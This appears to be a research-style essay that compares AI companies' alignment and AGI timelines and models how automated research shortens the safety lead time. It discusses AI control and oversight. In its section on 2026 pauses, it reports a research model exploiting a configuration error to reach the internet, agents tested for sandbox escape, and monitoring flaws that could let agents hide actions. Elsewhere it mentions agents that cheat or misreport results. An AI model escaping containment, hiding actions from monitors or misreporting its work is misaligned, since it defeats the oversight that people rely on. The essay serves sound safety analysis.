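Only OpenAI has given both an alignment date and an AGI date. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Altman has given rough forecasts for superintelligence. The March 2028 target falls almost five years before superintelligence on his longest forecast and slightly after it on his most recent one.

### The subtraction

In the table, a positive number means the alignment or safety date comes before the AGI date. Where a forecast is a range, the lead time is a range too.

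| Company | Alignment or safety date | AGI-side date | Subtraction | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2027: core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment solved | Superintelligence, March 2030 to December 2032 (Altman, September 2024) | July 2027 to March 2030, or to December 2032 | 32 to 65 months |
| OpenAI | July 2027: the same goal | "Early versions" of superintelligence, about February 2028 (Altman, February 2026) | July 2027 to February 2028 | 7 months |
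| OpenAI | March 2028: automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Superintelligence, March 2030 to December 2032 | March 2028 to March 2030, or to December 2032 | 24 to 57 months |
| OpenAI | March 2028: the same researcher | "Early versions" of superintelligence, about February 2028 | March 2028 back to February 2028 | −1 month |
| Anthropic | No date for automated alignment research | Powerful AI, as early as January 2027 to January 2028 (Amodei, January 2026) | Not possible | Unknown |
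| Anthropic | July 1, 2027: a strong majority of its security improvements | Automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027", read here as January to March | July 1 back to January 1, or to March 31 | −6 to −3 months |
| Google DeepMind | No date for automated alignment research | AGI, October 2028 to October 2029 (Hassabis, October 2026) | Not possible | Unknown |

The two shortest OpenAI figures depend on reading "a couple of years" as exactly 24 months. If Altman meant three years, both rise by 12 months. An early version of superintelligence may also be less dangerous than the finished version, which would give alignment researchers more time than these figures indicate.

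Still, OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher and for superintelligence have moved toward each other. In 2023, Leike expected the automated alignment researcher to be mostly done by mid-2026, 44 months before the earliest date for superintelligence implied by Altman's 2024 essay. OpenAI's current date for a researcher is about 20 months later than Leike's, and Altman's current date for superintelligence is about 25 months earlier than the one in his essay. As a result, the superintelligence date now falls about a month before the researcher date.

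Part of the change comes from the definitions. Leike's system was supposed to take over at least 99% of alignment research tasks. OpenAI's 2028 system is a general AI researcher, so it could be more capable overall and still be worse at alignment research.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to use an automated researcher to meet a goal by July 2027, but it now plans to have its researcher about eight months after that deadline. If it still means to meet the 2027 goal, it will have to use weaker agents than the researcher it is building. The goal has more likely lapsed without an announcement.

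The lead time must also be at least as long as the work takes. Leike allowed about a year for using the researcher after it was mostly built. A year from March 2028 is March 2029, which is a year before the start of Altman's 2024 range but 13 months after his newer date.

OpenAI can't rely on its own chief executive's forecast alone, because another company might build the dangerous system first. OpenAI's March 2028 date is 7 to 19 months before Hassabis expects AGI, but 2 to 14 months after Amodei thinks powerful AI could first appear. Amodei's dates are the earliest he considers plausible, not his best guess, so the second comparison describes a bad case.

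Anthropic's only negative number in the table is for security improvements, which are meant to protect its model weights and training from anyone trying to compromise them. These improvements matter for alignment research too, since nobody could trust the findings of an automated researcher whose training an attacker had altered. But the number doesn't measure how long Claude would have to work on alignment before powerful AI arrives.

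Google DeepMind has only an AGI date, which comes from Hassabis's interviews rather than the safety plan. To have AI doing most alignment research two years before AGI, Google DeepMind would need to reach that point between October 2026 and October 2027. The start of that window has already passed. The safety plan is an "anytime" plan with no deadline, but this doesn't give the researchers carrying it out any more time than anyone else.

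### How an automated researcher could shorten its own lead time

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do capabilities research. If it speeds up both, superintelligence will arrive earlier and some of the lead time will disappear. Kahn reported that many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because it isn't clear that alignment would keep up.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that on the day the automated researcher starts work, superintelligence is 24 months away and the remaining alignment work would take 18 months, both at the speed research was moving just before that day.

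| Assumption | Alignment work finished after | Superintelligence after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed for both | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| AI doubles the speed of both | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| AI doubles the speed of both, but 6 of the 18 months are human work that AI can't speed up | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| AI doubles the speed of capabilities research and makes alignment research 1.2 times as fast | 15 months | 12 months | −3 months |

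Even if AI helps both fields equally, the margin halves. That leaves people half as long to notice that something is wrong.

More generally, let *L* be the time to superintelligence and *W* the time the alignment work would take, both at normal speed. Let *c* be the speed-up in capabilities research and *a* the speed-up in alignment research. Alignment finishes first if *W/a* is less than *L/c*, or equivalently if *a/c* is greater than *W/L*. Here *W/L* is 18/24, or 0.75, so if capabilities research doubles in speed, alignment research has to become more than 1.5 times as fast to finish first.

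People have to read the evidence about a new model and agree on whether it is good enough, and they may not want to hand this work over to AI even when they could. Altman and Brockman both strongly oppose a gradual handover of control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If they keep people in charge of these decisions, this review will take about as long as it does now while the rest of the schedule gets shorter.

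METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to a doubling, but OpenAI's internal index has been rising only about 17% faster than the wider frontier did, and at that rate the 24 months would shrink to about 20.5. OpenAI also expects computing power to limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. But the speed-up might exceed a doubling. If research runs at twice the normal speed for the first half of the remaining progress and four times for the second half, superintelligence would arrive after nine months (6 + 3).

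Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. A forecast extrapolated from the past year already includes some of the help that AI gave researchers during that year, so halving the resulting interval because "AI will speed things up" would give a date that is too early. The AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, found and has now removed a version of this error in its own code. The code had treated the present rate of progress as if human researchers alone had produced it, which would have made the predicted dates too early.

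None of the chief executives has said how much acceleration his forecast includes. If Altman's "couple of years" already assumes that agents do much of the research, the lead time of about zero needs no further shortening. The longer lead times based on his 2024 essay are the most likely to need shortening, because he wrote it before agents were doing much research at OpenAI.

### Putting alignment first

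A company that controls an automated researcher can decide what it works on. Pachocki sees two main options. Developers can steer automated research toward alignment, monitoring and ways of keeping people involved, or they can coordinate to slow development until they are more confident in those measures. He wants developers to do both.

In the example's worst case, alignment finishes three months too late. Suppose the company keeps the automated researcher away from capabilities work for its first six months. Capabilities research then gets through 6 of the 24 months of work at normal speed, and the other 18 take 9 months at double speed. Superintelligence arrives after 15 months, just as the alignment work is finished. Stopping capabilities research completely for three months would have the same effect.

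So a fairly modest restriction can make a large difference, at least when the gap is small and no competitor takes advantage of it.

Pachocki gives one sign that OpenAI already sets priorities this way. He writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but it doesn't because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. This is evidence that OpenAI ranks both above mathematics research. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up some self-improvement for the sake of alignment, which would be a harder test of its priorities.

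Alignment research may not be cleanly separable from capabilities research. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress on AI in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an alignment method that also made early AI assistants work. Monitoring a model's chain of thought became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. An automated researcher told to work only on alignment would probably make some discoveries that also speed up capabilities, and its developers would be tempted to use them.

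The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* concludes that Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. That seems fair, though he also wants outside limits. He would turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated standards that developers must meet before continuing, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also expects general AI progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their monitoring. If developers respect that limit, progress will slow whenever monitoring gets worse, without anyone having to declare a pause.

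### What slowing down has meant so far

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. It first halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company also shifted resources toward safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

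Some work on Astra continued during this period. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models on runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This is close to what Pachocki recommends, but it was on a small scale and lasted less than three weeks.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software. Training resumed on October 1, and OpenAI announced this three weeks later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days,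 according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI said its tests had not found a route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

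Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The company still released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, Infobae reported. Brockman said that, outside model training, OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

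The two training pauses add up to about 25 days, or roughly 3% of a 24-month lead time. Even this overstates the delay, because OpenAI's researchers used much of the freed computing power on other models in August. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to such computing power. One obvious answer would be to reserve it for alignment research, but OpenAI has not said that it will.

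The time also went mostly to security. A company needs to keep agents inside their test environments, particularly if it wants to run very large numbers of them, but this doesn't show whether a smarter model will behave well. A developer could contain its agents perfectly in March 2028 and still not know how to align a superintelligence.

A pause in capabilities research lengthens the lead time between the automated researcher and superintelligence only if the researcher already exists and continues working on alignment during the pause. OpenAI would presumably build its automated researcher from the same frontier models that it stopped training, so halting them for a month before the researcher exists would delay both by about a month and leave the lead time unchanged. Human alignment researchers would still get the extra month. None of the 2026 pauses could have lengthened the lead time,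 because nobody had built the researcher yet.

#### Whether any date moved

No company is known to have changed a stated date because of the slowdown. OpenAI repeated its March 2028 target on September 6, a few weeks after the first pause and on the same day that Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" came out. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI thinks it can build the researcher safely by then, but Pachocki also wrote that he did not mean to recommend greatly accelerating deep learning research, especially in the short term. It would be useful to know whether he thinks March 2028 is still the right date for the industry, or only a date that OpenAI can meet.

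OpenAI does not appear to have revised the target after the September pause or said that the pause would affect it. This is unsurprising, since an 11-day pause is well within the uncertainty of any two-and-a-half-year plan.

Anthropic postponed its security research deadline in May, before the summer's incidents. When it retired its alignment goal in October, it did not connect that decision with slowing down. It is not known to have postponed any of the safety goals due in January 2027, so its delay in pretraining the next model could give its staff a little more time to meet them before that model arrives. Google DeepMind has not set a date that it could postpone.

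Altman sounded more worried in November than when he announced the target. He said it "would be very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four, Business Today reported. March 2028 is about 16 months into that period. On December 1 he still expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

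### What independent forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that it compares with later events. Its forecasts are unusually helpful here because they separate two milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The interval between the two milestones is the closest thing to a lead time in an independent forecast.

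In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, had kept rising quickly.

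OpenAI's March 2028 target is therefore about three months before Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder and more than two years before Lifland's. Kokotajlo expects fast progress, so the comparison suggests OpenAI's target is ambitious. But the two systems differ. A supervised AI researcher might meet OpenAI's standard while the company still needs many human engineers.

The group's next update, later in 2026, made the forecasts slightly earlier and added two new methods. The one it prefers starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at present and 20 for an Automated Coder. He assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months:

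1. Today's uplift minus one is 1, and the target is 19.
2. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, since log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2.
3. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

The resulting date depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. Much of the evidence for the growth rate also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias would not create a trend, but the bias could be growing as the staff become more enthusiastic.

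Another check compares events with the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Events have been moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed it describes. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates are earlier than OpenAI's target or about the same.

The group extrapolated from time horizons, coding uplift and AI company revenue, and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group acknowledges that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for it.

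Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, is less confident that an Automated Coder will arrive soon. The model gave him a 70% chance of one by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because of what the model might be missing. He puts the chance at 80% by January 2035.

The group now accounts for the need to train a new model before developers can benefit from most software improvements, which makes a very fast transition between the two milestones less likely. Halstead went further and set a minimum interval of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. But he also capped the interval at two, five or ten years in most simulations, because AI might also speed up chip production. Six months would be a very short lead time by Leike's standard of a year.

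All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. The group stated this explicitly because its members had not agreed on whether to allow for government action or other slowdowns. Further pauses would therefore delay the dates without showing that the forecasters were wrong.

Halstead thinks alignment, together with the quality of a model's own reasoning about what is true, could be what delays the Automated Coder, because companies can't hand all their engineering to agents that cheat or misreport their results. In that case, developers would have to solve part of the alignment problem before automation took off, and the most dangerous period would start later. But they might solve only the part that affects code, leaving misalignment that appears in unfamiliar situations.

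A paper published in late September 2026 by more than 20 researchers is closer in subject to OpenAI's target because it is about research rather than coding or AGI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, about three months after OpenAI's target of March 2028. Together with the AI Futures forecasts, this makes OpenAI's date look early but not absurd.

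The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record ("superforecasters"), reported far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. OpenAI's target would then fall about 22 or 19 years before AGI, so OpenAI could miss it by a decade and still have time left before AGI.

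There are three reasons not to plan around those numbers. The survey took place in April and May, before the acceleration that METR described in November. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its definition of AGI requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could be an excellent machine learning researcher, and speed up the development of its successors, years before it met that standard as a judge or novelist.
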